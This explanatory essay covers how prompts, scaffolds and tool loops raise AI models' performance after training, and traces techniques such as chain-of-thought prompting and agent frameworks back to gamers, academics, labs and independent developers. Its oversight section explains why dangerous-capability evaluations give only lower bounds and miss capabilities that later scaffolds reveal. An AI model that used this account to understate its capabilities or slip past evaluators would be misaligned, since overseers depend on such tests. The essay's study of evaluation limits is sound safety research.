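# Who Improves the Use of AI Models After Training, and What Oversight Fits Each Source

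## What elicitation improvements are and why their source matters

Capability elicitation is the work of getting a trained AI model to show what it can do. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text using billions of stored numbers called weights. A company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google sets the weights during training, at great expense, and then releases the model or sells access to it. Anyone with access can then look for ways to get better results, such as wording the request better, connecting a calculator or a web browser, writing software that lets the model try again after a mistake, or using more computation on each question. These methods don't change the weights, but they can change the results a lot, and the people who find them may have nothing to do with the company that trained the model.

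### One task, four ways

Suppose someone asks a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. (The answer is 89 and 97. The strongest models of 2026 would find this trivial, so picture a weaker one.)

A bare prompt contains only the request, and the model answers immediately with a pair of numbers. A language model computes each piece of its reply from the text that precedes that piece. When it answers immediately, it has no written working to build on, so the pair is close to a guess.

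A step-by-step prompt adds an instruction to reason before answering. The model might then write that the next square above 8,633 is 93², or 8,649; that the difference is 16, or 4²; and that the number is therefore (93 − 4) × (93 + 4). Each line becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next. An arithmetic mistake still ruins the answer. Labs have since trained many models to write out such working unprompted, so a technique that starts outside the weights can later be trained into them.

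In a tool loop, software around the model gives it a way to run Python code. The model writes a few lines that try every possible divisor. It can only produce text, so the software runs the code, pastes the output into the conversation and calls the model again. If the code crashes, the software pastes in the error message instead, and the model fixes the code. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit.

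The last route is to make several attempts and select one. The software asks the same question ten times, multiplies each pair of numbers and keeps a pair that gives 8,633. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that is right 30% of the time would then find a right answer within ten tries 97% of the time. Real attempts by one model tend to share mistakes, so the true gain is smaller. The method also needs an easy way to recognise a right answer. Multiplication provides one here, but legal arguments have no comparable check, so builders fall back on taking the most common answer or asking a second model to judge.

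*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques of all these kinds, along with set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers.

### Scaffolds, harnesses and frameworks

Prompting means changing the text that goes into the model. A scaffold is the software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and controls when it stops. A model combined with a scaffold is an agent.

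Many 2026 papers call the same thing a "harness", but they use the word inconsistently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops that distinction because in practice the software keeps reassembling the instructions as it runs. "Scaffold" in the broad sense covers both. An evaluation harness is a separate tool that gives test tasks to a finished agent and scores the results.

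*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition with four requirements: a loop in which each step depends on the result of the last, tools that can change something outside the model, active choice of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, meets this definition. The toy tool loop above does not, because it pastes everything back into the context without choosing.

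An agent framework, such as LangGraph or CrewAI, is a reusable library for building scaffolds. One change by its developers can reach every scaffold that other people have built on it, which complicates any count of who improved what.

According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto used the phrase "harness engineering" in passing in February 2026, Trivedy defined it when writing about work at LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, and academic papers followed.

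### The elicitation gap

A test score belongs to a model and a scaffold together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write it as B(M, H), for model M and harness H, and object that leaderboards credit the number to M alone. Their notation makes the elicitation gap easy to state. If testers used scaffold H₀, and 𝓗ₜ is the set of scaffolds that anyone has built by date *t*, then the gap at that date is

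$$G(t) = \max_{H \in \mathcal{H}_t} B(M,H) - B(M,H_0)$$

M is the same on both sides. The set 𝓗ₜ grows as people build and hardly ever shrinks, so the gap widens or stays the same. Nobody can measure the gap's final size, because that would require the best scaffold anyone will ever write. The gap can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software-repair problems under light elicitation and 62.2% under heavy elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method describes only a test configuration.

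Despite its name, elicitation only partly draws out abilities the model already had. In the tool loop above, Python did the division. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more extensive case, in which strong models built scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on four published sets of questions about what people in a described scene believe or want. Each builder saw 195 labelled examples, wrote a scaffold, looked at its errors and revised it. A human then ran the finished program on 3,900 questions, for which the builder had never had the full set of answers. The best scaffold raised average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91 without changing the weaker model's weights. Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, routing each type of question to its own procedure and enforcing a strict answer format. On one of the four sets, the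 best scaffolds had in effect turned the questions into rules.

It would be odd to call that a hidden ability of GPT-5.4-mini. The distinction may not matter much for judging risk, since a person who wants a harmful task done doesn't care which component does it. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) accordingly recommends that institutions evaluate the model and harness together.

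### Where elicitation ends and training begins

The natural dividing line is whether a method changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific body of data) does, but changing a prompt or a scaffold does not.

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after its main training, whether or not it requires additional training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) sorts these techniques into five types: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Prompting and scaffolding need no additional training, while data enhancements always do. Tool use and solution choice sometimes do, since a builder may fine-tune the model to call a tool or train a second model to rate the first one's answers.

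Davidson and colleagues compare these different enhancements using the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without it would need an estimated C′ of training computation to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Toolformer's gain on those tests is therefore above 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

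These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took scores from other researchers' papers, and those researchers had an incentive to pick flattering benchmarks. A gain of 20 on arithmetic also does not mean the model is 20 times better in general. For agents, the measure can fail entirely, because no amount of extra training lets a model without tools browse the web.

Safety testers often define elicitation more broadly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that counts fine-tuning as elicitation because testers should match the resources of the people they worry about. The broader definition makes sense for testing, but the narrower one is more useful for studying who makes improvements, because prompting and fine-tuning are open to different people. Anyone who can send a model text can try a new prompt, while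 fine-tuning requires either a copy of the weights or a service that the lab runs and can monitor.

### Users, producers and suppliers

Eric von Hippel's *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) tested economists' long-held assumption that the companies that sell products also invent them. It sorted inventors by how they benefit from an invention, a variable he called the functional source of innovation. Users benefit by using the invention, manufacturers (called "producers" in his later work) by making and selling it, and suppliers by selling the parts or materials it needs. The label describes a firm's relation to a particular invention, so Boeing is a producer of aircraft and a user of machine tools.

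The source of innovation varied widely between fields. Users developed 90% of the major innovations in machinery for pultrusion, a way of making fibre-reinforced plastic, and most of those in scientific instruments, which von Hippel first studied in 1976. Manufacturers developed 94% of those in tractor shovels. In equipment for attaching terminals to wires, suppliers developed the largest share, 56%. The samples outside instruments were small (10 innovations for pultrusion, 16 for shovels), but differences this wide are hard to attribute to chance.

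Von Hippel's first explanation is that people innovate where they expect an attractive profit, which depends on their role. A manufacturer that improves its own machinery can keep the improvement secret and have lower costs than its rivals. A machine maker has to show the improvement to customers to sell it, so imitators see it too.

The second explanation, from von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), is that some knowledge is "sticky", meaning that it is costly to move from where it arises. Users know best what a job requires, and producers often know best how to build a solution. An inventor needs both kinds of knowledge, but people mostly work with what they already know, so users tend to invent new kinds of things and producers tend to improve what already exists. For example, retailers devised new approaches to managing inventory, while the makers of inventory systems improved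 the equipment. In a later essay for BBVA OpenMind, von Hippel cites evidence that this effect persists when researchers control for expected profit.

Sticky knowledge suggests a division of labour in improving the use of AI models. A lab knows how it trained its model and which tool-call formats the model has seen in training, while an accountant knows what goes wrong in a year-end close. Outsiders would then probably be the first to get a model to do a new kind of job, and labs would make familiar jobs more reliable, though this prediction could easily be wrong.

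It is harder to tell who profits from an improvement. A lab that charges by the amount of text processed can earn from an improvement it gives away, if people then use the model more. A bank with an unusually good prompt has the same reason as the factory owner to keep it secret, so its improvement would not appear in any public record. The theory also assumes that innovators can't easily switch roles, which is truer of factories than of software. Someone who writes a coding tool for their own use can be selling subscriptions to it a month later.

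Von Hippel calls someone a lead user if they have a need before most others do and stand to gain a lot from meeting it. He uses "free revealing" to mean giving an invention away so that anyone can copy it. Windsurfing offers an example of both. In 1978 Larry Stanley, one of a small group in Hawaii who had begun jumping off waves, was tired of losing his board in mid-air. He remembered an experimental board with footstraps and tried it, and it worked. Within a day or two, others among the ten or so people who sailed together had put straps on their own boards, even though a footstrap is harder to copy than a prompt. Twenty years later, a large share of the boards on sale included innovations that users had developed for this kind of sailing.

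### Five classes of source

Public records seldom show why someone built an improvement, but a leaderboard entry or code repository usually gives a name and perhaps an employer. A workable scheme therefore sorts improvements first by who made them and considers their functional role second.

| Source class | Who belongs to it | How it usually benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers (labs) | Companies that train frontier models | Sell access to the model; also use it themselves |
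| Agent companies | Firms that build and sell scaffolds around models they did not train | Sell the tool; use the model |
| Academics | Researchers at universities | Publications and reputation |
| Independent developers | People working outside any employer's or university's project, including hobbyists | Own use, enjoyment, reputation |
| AI systems | Models that design prompts or scaffolds for themselves or for other models | No return of their own in von Hippel's sense; whoever runs them gains |

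Agent companies are the most obvious example of firms that are hard to classify. The firm behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is a user of any model it rents from a lab and the producer of the editor. To the firm, the lab is a component supplier. Von Hippel resolves such cases by classifying the improvement, sometimes down to a single feature. An electrician who makes a light switch easier to wire is a user-innovator, because electricians use the wiring. By the same reasoning, an agent company is a producer-innovator when it improves the way its product searches a customer's code, and a user-innovator when its staff write a script that gets a model to sort the company's own bug reports, at least until the script ships as a feature.

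The same split between users and producers exists inside labs. An engineer who spends a weekend getting the lab's model to organise family photographs is a user, even though she works for a producer. Von Hippel credits an invention to whoever first brought it to a useful state, so hers would still count as a user's if the lab later sold it, though the public record would probably show only the lab.

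Affiliations can also be mixed. *AI4AI at Test-Time* has a first author who lists both Salesforce and the University of Illinois, and the paper by Zhang and colleagues has an independent researcher among its university authors. Any count needs a rule for such cases, and the totals will depend on that rule.

AI systems fit the theory worst. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, the builder models designed the scaffolds, but people picked the tasks, supplied the examples and ran the final test. Calling the AI system the source identifies who did the design work but not who decided that it should be done, which is what an overseer would most want to know. Most of AI involves innovators with mixed roles. Von Hippel noted in 1988 that his studies had mostly covered innovators with a single role and that mixed cases still needed study.

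### The oversight problem

Testers examine a model at one date, with the scaffolds they have, so Davidson and colleagues concluded early on that a score on a test of dangerous capabilities is a lower bound. They recommend testing with the best enhancements available and adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They also point out that rules aimed at large training runs miss improvements made after training. A better prompt costs almost nothing, while training GPT-4 took roughly $50 million worth of computation, which few organisations could pay for.

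How much a clean test result shows depends on the scaffold. Suppose a test method draws out a dangerous skill in half of all attempts when the model has the skill, and never when it lacks it. A model with the skill would fail five attempts in a row only one time in 32, so five failures are fair evidence that the skill is absent. Now suppose the skill appears reliably only under a scaffold that nobody has written yet, and the testers' method draws it out one time in a hundred. A model with the skill would then fail all five attempts 95% of the time, and the testers would have learned almost nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests estimating the rate by trying the method on a reference model known to have the skill, but that calibrates the method only against skills that existing scaffolds can reach.

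*The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have in numerous cases drawn out hidden capabilities, sometimes long after a model's release. A developer can try to find such capabilities first by recruiting stand-ins at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. But Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that no developer can produce a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. Developers can still forecast that community's improvements and watch for them.

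How well each kind of oversight can work depends on who makes the improvements. A lab can retest its own new scaffold before shipping it, and it has a contract with any agent company that buys access to its model. It has no such control over someone who downloads open weights and posts a script that improves the model's performance. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues still listed as open questions which actors had found the better techniques and what resources that had taken.

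## Tracing techniques to the people who first used them

In the 1970s, von Hippel investigated who had invented laboratory equipment by listing innovations and tracing each one back to whoever had first made it work. The method also suits AI techniques, because many of them have dated records on forums, in code repositories and in papers.

### 111 instrument innovations

Von Hippel's 1976 study covers four instruments: the gas chromatograph (which separates the chemicals in a mixture), the nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, the ultraviolet spectrophotometer and the transmission electron microscope. He chose to follow a few instruments for twenty years or more, rather than take a random sample of all instruments, so that the market and industry would stay roughly constant from one innovation to the next and he could see any change over time in who innovates.

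Experts from manufacturers and laboratories named the improvements that had significantly raised an instrument's performance over the best existing practice, and they nearly always agreed. They identified 44 major improvements in addition to the four original devices. Von Hippel also wanted to include minor improvements for all four instruments, but participants couldn't reliably remember how those had come about. He included them only for the electron microscope, taking 63 from experts' lists and suppliers' catalogues.

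Von Hippel required a scientific journal article with data from a device as evidence that the device had reached a useful state. Crediting whoever first reached that state leaves out people who only had the idea or were only the first to sell the product. One advantage of this rule is that two researchers who disagree about users and manufacturers can still apply it and get the same answer.

Among the innovations whose origin the researchers could establish, users had developed all four original instruments, 36 of the 44 major improvements and 32 of the 46 minor improvements, or 77% of the total (72 of 94). The origins of another 17 improvements remained unknown. If manufacturers had developed all 17, the users' share would fall to 65%, so the main finding would still hold.

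Spinning the sample in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer was one of the major improvements, and its history was typical. The spectrometer needs a very even magnetic field, and Felix Bloch, a physicist at Stanford, suggested spinning the sample to average out the unevenness. Two of his students, Anderson and Arnold, built a spinner and showed that it worked. The suggestion and the test appeared in the same issue of *Physical Review* in April 1954. Engineers from Varian, then the only manufacturer, visited the laboratory, examined the prototype and had a commercial version on the market by December.

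Of the 36 major user improvements, 26 came from innovators employed by universities or research institutes, four from employees of private manufacturing firms, and one from a self-employed innovator. The innovator's employment is unknown for the other five. Someone employed as an academic can therefore also be a user by function.

Von Hippel also checked two ways the count could mislead. A few prolific inventors might account for most of the user cases, so he recounted with only the earliest case for each person or firm. Users had developed 18 of the remaining 20. Manufacturers might also have been working on the same inventions independently and finished second. But most manufacturers told him their product derived from the user's device, and 28 of 36 commercial versions used the same operating principle as the user's prototype, which would be very unlikely if two groups had solved the problem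 separately.

### Where the pattern fails

The main source of innovation varies by field. Users dominated in the instrument study, but when von Hippel applied the same method to plastics additives, he found that manufacturers had developed 92% of those whose origin was known. Users also dominated in pultrusion, where the innovating firms were small job shops without research departments. Typically, someone on the factory floor faced a huge order, such as thousands of feet of rod for fishing poles, and built a machine from parts that were lying around.

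The study of tractor shovels is the most useful warning against relying on anecdotes. Von Hippel's group listed the important improvements, traced each one, and found that manufacturers had developed almost all of them. A user had fully developed only one, a coupler for attachments that a farmer built for his own farm. Before the study, the group had expected to find user innovation, because everyone they talked to in construction had a story about a crew that modified a machine overnight to meet a deadline. Those stories may well have been true. AI has plenty of similar stories about hobbyists, which show that hobbyists sometimes innovate but are weak evidence of how often they do.

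Von Hippel's study of semiconductor and circuit-board manufacturing contains a closer analogy to prompting. Users developed all seven of the improvements that required no new equipment and changed only how people operated the machines they already had. A prompt also changes how someone operates an existing machine, and trying one requires even less than trying a new factory procedure. Seven cases are too few to settle anything about language models, but they give a reason to expect users to be more prominent in prompting than in, say, fine-tuning.

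### The method in five steps

Applied to AI, the method looks like this:

1. Fix the sample before looking at who invented what. A list of techniques that "everyone knows hobbyists invented" will give a large share to hobbyists.
2. Find the first working use of each technique, with a rule for what counts as working. Journal data served for instruments. For a prompt, the rule might require a published transcript, or a score on a set of questions.
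3. Record the maker's employer and functional role at that date. Jobs change quickly in AI, so a later biography can be wrong.
4. Date the spread: the first public description, the first copies, the first paper and the first commercial product.
5. Look for evidence that later makers copied the earlier one, such as a citation, an acknowledgement or a shared peculiarity. Without it, treat independent rediscovery as possible.

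The last step in tracing a technique, showing that later users got it from the first, is harder for prompts than for instruments. Spinning a sample in a magnetic field is an unusual idea, so a second device that does it probably copies the first. But mathematics teachers routinely ask students to show their working, so two people who try this on a language model may have thought of it independently.

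Innovators that both make and use a product are also hard to classify. General Electric developed the plastic polycarbonate and was both a producer and a heavy user of it, so von Hippel coded the plastic as half a user innovation and half a manufacturer innovation.

### Step-by-step prompting

The best-documented case is getting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This section counts only cases where changing the text of the request is enough to produce the steps, in a model that nobody has trained to write them. That excludes the work of Ling and colleagues, who as early as 2017 trained a model to write explanations on the way to answering algebra problems.

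OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and began giving selected developers access in June. The public mostly encountered the model through AI Dungeon, a game described in WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*. The player types what a character does, and a language model continues the story. The Utah startup Latitude had launched the game in December 2019, and in the summer of 2020 OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-3, a newer and more powerful model.

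OpenAI's own paper had found that GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when asked for the answer directly. According to the essayist Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), players of the game and early users of OpenAI's service discovered in July 2020 that they could get correct answers by writing a scene in which the player asks a fictional character to work through the problem one step at a time.

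The surviving evidence consists of screenshots and posts. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists threads from 2020 on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in which players got characters from a Japanese fantasy series and a romance game to do arithmetic. It also lists two posts of 17 July 2020 by the Twitter user KaryoKleptid. The directory gives only the year for the 4chan threads, so it doesn't establish which example came first. An article by Reisner in The Atlantic brought the story to a wider public in April 2026, under a headline that credits 4chan gamers with accidentally inventing AI reasoning. The dated evidence supports the more careful claim in Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a digest of that article, that the gamers were "among the first people in the world" to see the technique in action.

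Zachary Robertson's post *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) contains the fullest account of how the early experiments worked. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, repeatedly taking off the first number and adding it to the sum of the rest. In AI Dungeon, the model first suggested how to divide the task. Robertson then ran two sessions, one that returned the first number and another that kept the running total, and passed results between them. The model made mistakes in larger additions, which Robertson corrected with further prompts. Robertson called the idea "un-original" but reported knowing of no earlier implementation. A few months later, Robertson's slides for a talk, *GPT3* (2020), listed breaking up questions as a standard part of prompt engineering.

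All these people were users by function. The players were enjoying a game, and Latitude and OpenAI, which sold access to the game and the model, had no evident part in the discovery. Among the five source classes, these users belong with the independent developers, although most of them probably wouldn't call themselves developers.

There is a simple model of why the technique works. Gwern supposes that a problem takes *n* steps and that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, so that the whole answer is right with probability

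$$P(\text{correct}) = p^{\,n}$$

If the chance of getting each step right is *p*, the chance of getting five steps right is 59% when *p* = 0.9 and 95% when *p* = 0.99. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, and small gains per step multiply into a large gain overall. He guesses that matching this improvement with a larger model and ordinary prompts might take a tenfold increase in scale.

The model's size also helps to explain when the technique was discovered. Writing out the steps hardly helps a small model, because it makes too many mistakes at each one. Gwern reports that the effect seemed to appear only above about 80 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion, while the largest version of its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion, so the discovery had to wait for access to GPT-3. OpenAI's staff had that access first, but they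 tested arithmetic mostly by asking for the answer without the steps.

### From forum posts to papers

The first paper to pick up the technique, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), came from outside the labs and universities, and Reynolds and McDonell, who wrote it, listed no affiliation with either. They described prompts that make a model break a problem into parts before answering, and others that get the model to write its own instructions for a task. They credited Robertson for the dialogue that guides GPT-3 through the steps and KaryoKleptid for similar experiments in AI Dungeon, and presented their own work as a synthesis of such explorations. Because they acknowledged these sources, it is certain that they copied the technique.

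The same paper gives a smaller example of a capability that the lab had underestimated. OpenAI had tested GPT-3's French-to-English translation with and without solved examples in the prompt, and the examples seemed to help a lot. Reynolds and McDonell tried a prompt with no examples, only "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it. With this format, one of the smaller GPT-3 models scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. OpenAI's prompt without examples had scored 22.4, and even with ten examples it reached only 27.9 when Reynolds and McDonell reproduced it. Adding one solved example to their own format lowered the score, since the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story. They had money for only one translation task and had to infer which model OpenAI's service was running, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

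Google's work began to appear in November 2021, when Nye and colleagues showed that models were much better at long addition and predicting the output of computer programs if they first wrote intermediate results to a "scratchpad". Nye was an MIT doctoral student working at Google. In most of the experiments the team fine-tuned the models to use the scratchpad, so much of the paper falls outside the narrow definition. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues, also at Google, published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, which gave the technique its usual name. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt for the model to imitate. In May 2022 Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, showed that the technique worked without examples. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

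It is unclear how much of this came from the gamers. Gwern writes that the technique has been "rediscovered" repeatedly, first by EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and then by academics. His quotation marks leave some room for doubt about how independent the rediscoveries were. The papers suggest two lines of descent. Kojima and colleagues tested alternative sentences, including one about splitting the problem into steps, which they took from Reynolds and McDonell and which scored 72.2%. That connects the Tokyo paper, through Reynolds and McDonell, to the AI Dungeon players, although it doesn't show that Kojima's team got its main idea from there. Wei and colleagues presented their method as a combination of GPT-3's few-example prompting with earlier research on training models to give explanations, including the 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues. That research could easily have led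 them to the technique without any contribution from 4chan.

The players were probably first, and at least one later group built on their work, but nobody has shown that the most influential paper did. Von Hippel's criterion requires only that users got a working result first. He made a stronger claim about instruments, that manufacturers had mostly taken over the users' designs, but nobody has shown that the same happened here.

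### Weeks or years

The delay between a model's release and the discovery of what it can do depends heavily on where one looks for the discovery.

| Date | What appeared | Time since the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2020 | OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 | |
| 17 July 2020 | KaryoKleptid's posts | 7 weeks |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | almost 9 months |
| November 2021 | Google's scratchpad paper | 18 months |
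| January 2022 | Google's chain-of-thought paper | 20 months |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues' single sentence | 24 months |

In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, an online research note, Matuschak counts 19 months from the GPT-3 paper to the chain-of-thought paper (the dates above make it 20). He concludes that people learned a year and a half later that a public model was much more capable than they had thought. He takes this as a lesson about risk and suspects that reliable evaluation before release may therefore be impossible.

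The record of what users did changes this lesson somewhat. Readers of Google's papers didn't learn of the capability for a year and a half, but people playing with the model found it in under two months. Most of them didn't have access at the start of that period, and the July posts came about five weeks after OpenAI opened its service in June. A developer that gave a few thousand curious people early access and paid attention to their odder successes might have found the technique before a wider release. A two-week evaluation that relies on the testers' own prompts would probably still miss it.

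The five weeks would have been less useful than they look in hindsight. In July 2020, the posts about arithmetic were among many claims of amazing things GPT-3 had done, and some of those claims didn't hold up. A commenter on Robertson's post tried the same kind of prompt in AI Dungeon, got an irrelevant answer, and couldn't reproduce other people's demonstrations either. Robertson replied that the model needed more patience and more information, which was true in this case, but people also say this to defend results that aren't real. Someone watching the forums for dangerous capabilities would have had to test hundreds of such claims. But Gwern's page on GPT-3 singled out the technique as a remarkable new ability, so an overseer who read that one page would have learned of it well before it appeared in the literature.

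### What the labs' papers added

Google deserves credit for more than writing up what gamers already knew. The early demonstrations depended on a human who noticed mistakes and typed a helpful reply. Another commenter on Robertson's post pointed out that people would be tempted to share the cases where it was hardest to see how much the human was contributing. A transcript of one successful conversation isn't enough to separate the model's contribution from the person's.

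Wei and colleagues took the person out of the process by writing the worked examples in advance. They generally used the same examples for every question in a test, and counted the right answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the score of Google's largest model, PaLM, rose from 18% to 57%. They also compared several families of models at different sizes, and found that the benefit appeared at around 100 billion parameters. Their tests covered common-sense questions and symbol puzzles as well as arithmetic. Kojima and colleagues then removed the examples, so anyone could apply the technique to a new problem without preparing anything.

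These contributions were measurement, scale and generality. Scale was practically out of reach for hobbyists, who had no access to PaLM. In von Hippel's instrument histories, manufacturers usually did similar work, taking a device that worked in one laboratory and making it reliable and convenient. He called this work relatively minor and did not count it as the innovation. That judgement seems too harsh for prompts, because a technique that a script can apply a million times poses a different risk from one that needs a clever person at the keyboard.

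Who was first thus depends on what counts as a working result. If one correct answer that a bare prompt would have missed is enough, users were first by a wide margin. If the technique has to raise the score on a fixed test with no human help, Google was first. A tracing study should report both dates, and overseers could use the earlier one as a warning and the later one as a deadline.

Researchers later trained models to use the technique themselves. In STaR (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that led to right answers and fine-tuned the model on them. Gwern notes that training on such data was standard by 2023. OpenAI went much further with o1, released in September 2024. The company used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to make the model produce long stretches of reasoning without being asked.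 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published a recipe for the same kind of model in January 2025.

This absorption hides the technique's origin, so someone who uses a reasoning model today sees a lab's product feature, much as the buyer of a Varian spectrometer saw a Varian feature. It also moves the baseline against which testers measure the elicitation gap, since models now apply the technique even when given a bare prompt. The labs' adoption of the technique didn't settle why it works. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which cutting out half of the written reasoning barely reduced performance, so at least some of that text doesn't contribute to the answer in the way it appears to.

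### Seven scaffolds and frameworks

Scaffolds are easier to date than prompts because their makers usually publish code under a name. The table gives the first public release of seven well-known ones and the main maker's position on that date.

| Name | First release | Maker and position at the time | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | October 2022 | Shunyu Yao, Princeton doctoral student, during a Google internship | Academic or lab |
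| LangChain | October 2022 | Harrison Chase, employee of a machine-learning startup, as a side project | Independent |
| AutoGPT | March 2023 | Toran Bruce Richards, founder of a small video-game company | Independent |
| SWE-agent | April 2024 | John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and others at Princeton | Academic |
| Model Context Protocol | November 2024 | David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, Anthropic engineers | Lab |
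| Claude Code | February 2025 | Boris Cherny and colleagues, Anthropic | Lab |
| OpenClaw | November 2025, under another name | Peter Steinberger, software developer working on his own | Independent |

ReAct is a pattern in which the model writes a line of reasoning, takes an action such as a Wikipedia search, and reads the result before writing the next line. OpenAI's WebGPT had already used a loop of this kind to browse the web in December 2021, but OpenAI had fine-tuned it to do so. ReAct showed that a few examples in the prompt could be enough. Given the date of the internship, one can correctly code the paper as either a university's or a lab's.

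The people behind LangChain and AutoGPT changed roles quickly. Chase's library became a venture-backed company within months, and Richards's project also became a business. Someone who looked up either of them a year later would have coded the source as an agent company. Steinberger's role changed quickly too. He had earlier founded a software company, and he built OpenClaw as his own project. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. He joined OpenAI in February 2026, a few months after releasing it.

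Richards published AutoGPT about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, and it became one of the most popular repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It takes a goal, has the model split the goal into tasks and runs them in a loop without further instructions. It often got stuck and repeated itself, so its first version might not qualify as an innovation under a rule that demands documented useful output, though it plainly gave many people the idea. SWE-agent, which lets a model fix bugs in real software, fits that rule much better. The Princeton group published the code along with a score of about 12% on a standard test, when models without such a scaffold had solved less than 4% of the problems. Three weeks earlier, the agent company Cognition had announced a similar result for its own coding agent, Devin. It kept the code private, so outsiders could learn that such a result was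 possible but couldn't copy Devin.

Both Anthropic entries grew out of their makers' own needs. Soria Parra has described the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools and data, as a response to his annoyance at copying text back and forth between Claude and his code editor. Cherny first built Claude Code as an experiment for himself, and it spread among Anthropic's staff before customers got it. Von Hippel would recognise both as user innovation inside a producer. Independent developers had built parts of the idea earlier. Paul Gauthier's Aider, an open-source tool for editing code with a model from the command line, dates from 2023.

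Three of the seven entries are clearly independent and none belongs to an agent company, but these counts can't be used to estimate the true shares. The list consists of famous projects, not a representative sample, and most of the projects that became famous had public code. Agent companies have less reason to publish their code, so their improvements tend to be missing.

### Coding a sample of papers

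A survey of published techniques offers a less arbitrary list, and the one by Davidson and colleagues also measures improvements on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers could classify each technique by the institution of the paper's first author, then count the techniques equally or weight them by gain. The table shows a small version of this, with one well-known technique for each of the survey's five types. The five papers date from 2021 to 2023, so the table is a historical illustration, not an estimate of who makes improvements now.

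| Type | Technique | First author's institution | Rough gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer | Meta | 20 |
| Prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | Google | 9 |
| Scaffolding | ReAct | Princeton | no estimate |
| Choosing among solutions | Verifiers for maths problems | OpenAI | 29 |
| Fine-tuning data | InstructGPT | OpenAI | 135 |

The figure for Toolformer comes from Davidson and colleagues. The others are ratios of the model sizes in the original papers, a crude stand-in for training compute. For example, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters solved about 30% of the GSM8K problems with chain-of-thought prompting, while one with 540 billion solved 18% without it, so the size ratio is about 9. A verifier, a second model that rates candidate answers, let a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperform one with 175 billion. InstructGPT is GPT-3 fine-tuned on human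 demonstrations and ratings, and human judges preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Counted equally, labs have four of the five techniques and academics one. Weighted by gain, labs have everything, because ReAct has no estimate and drops out. InstructGPT alone accounts for 70% of the total weight, which is a sign that the weighting is wrong. Gains in compute multiply when techniques combine (a factor of 9 followed by a factor of 20 would give 180 if the two were independent), so it makes more sense to add their logarithms:

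$$w_i = \frac{\ln g_i}{\sum_j \ln g_j}$$

Here *gᵢ* is the gain from technique *i*, and *wᵢ* is its share of the total. InstructGPT's share falls to 36%, and chain-of-thought prompting's rises from 5% to 16%.

If we credit each technique to its first known user instead of its first author, chain-of-thought prompting moves from Google to the AI Dungeon players. Independent developers then go from no techniques to one in five, or 16% by logarithmic weight, so correcting one row adds a whole class of source. Nobody knows how many other rows would change if someone traced them with the same care, because few techniques have had someone like Gwern to save the screenshots.

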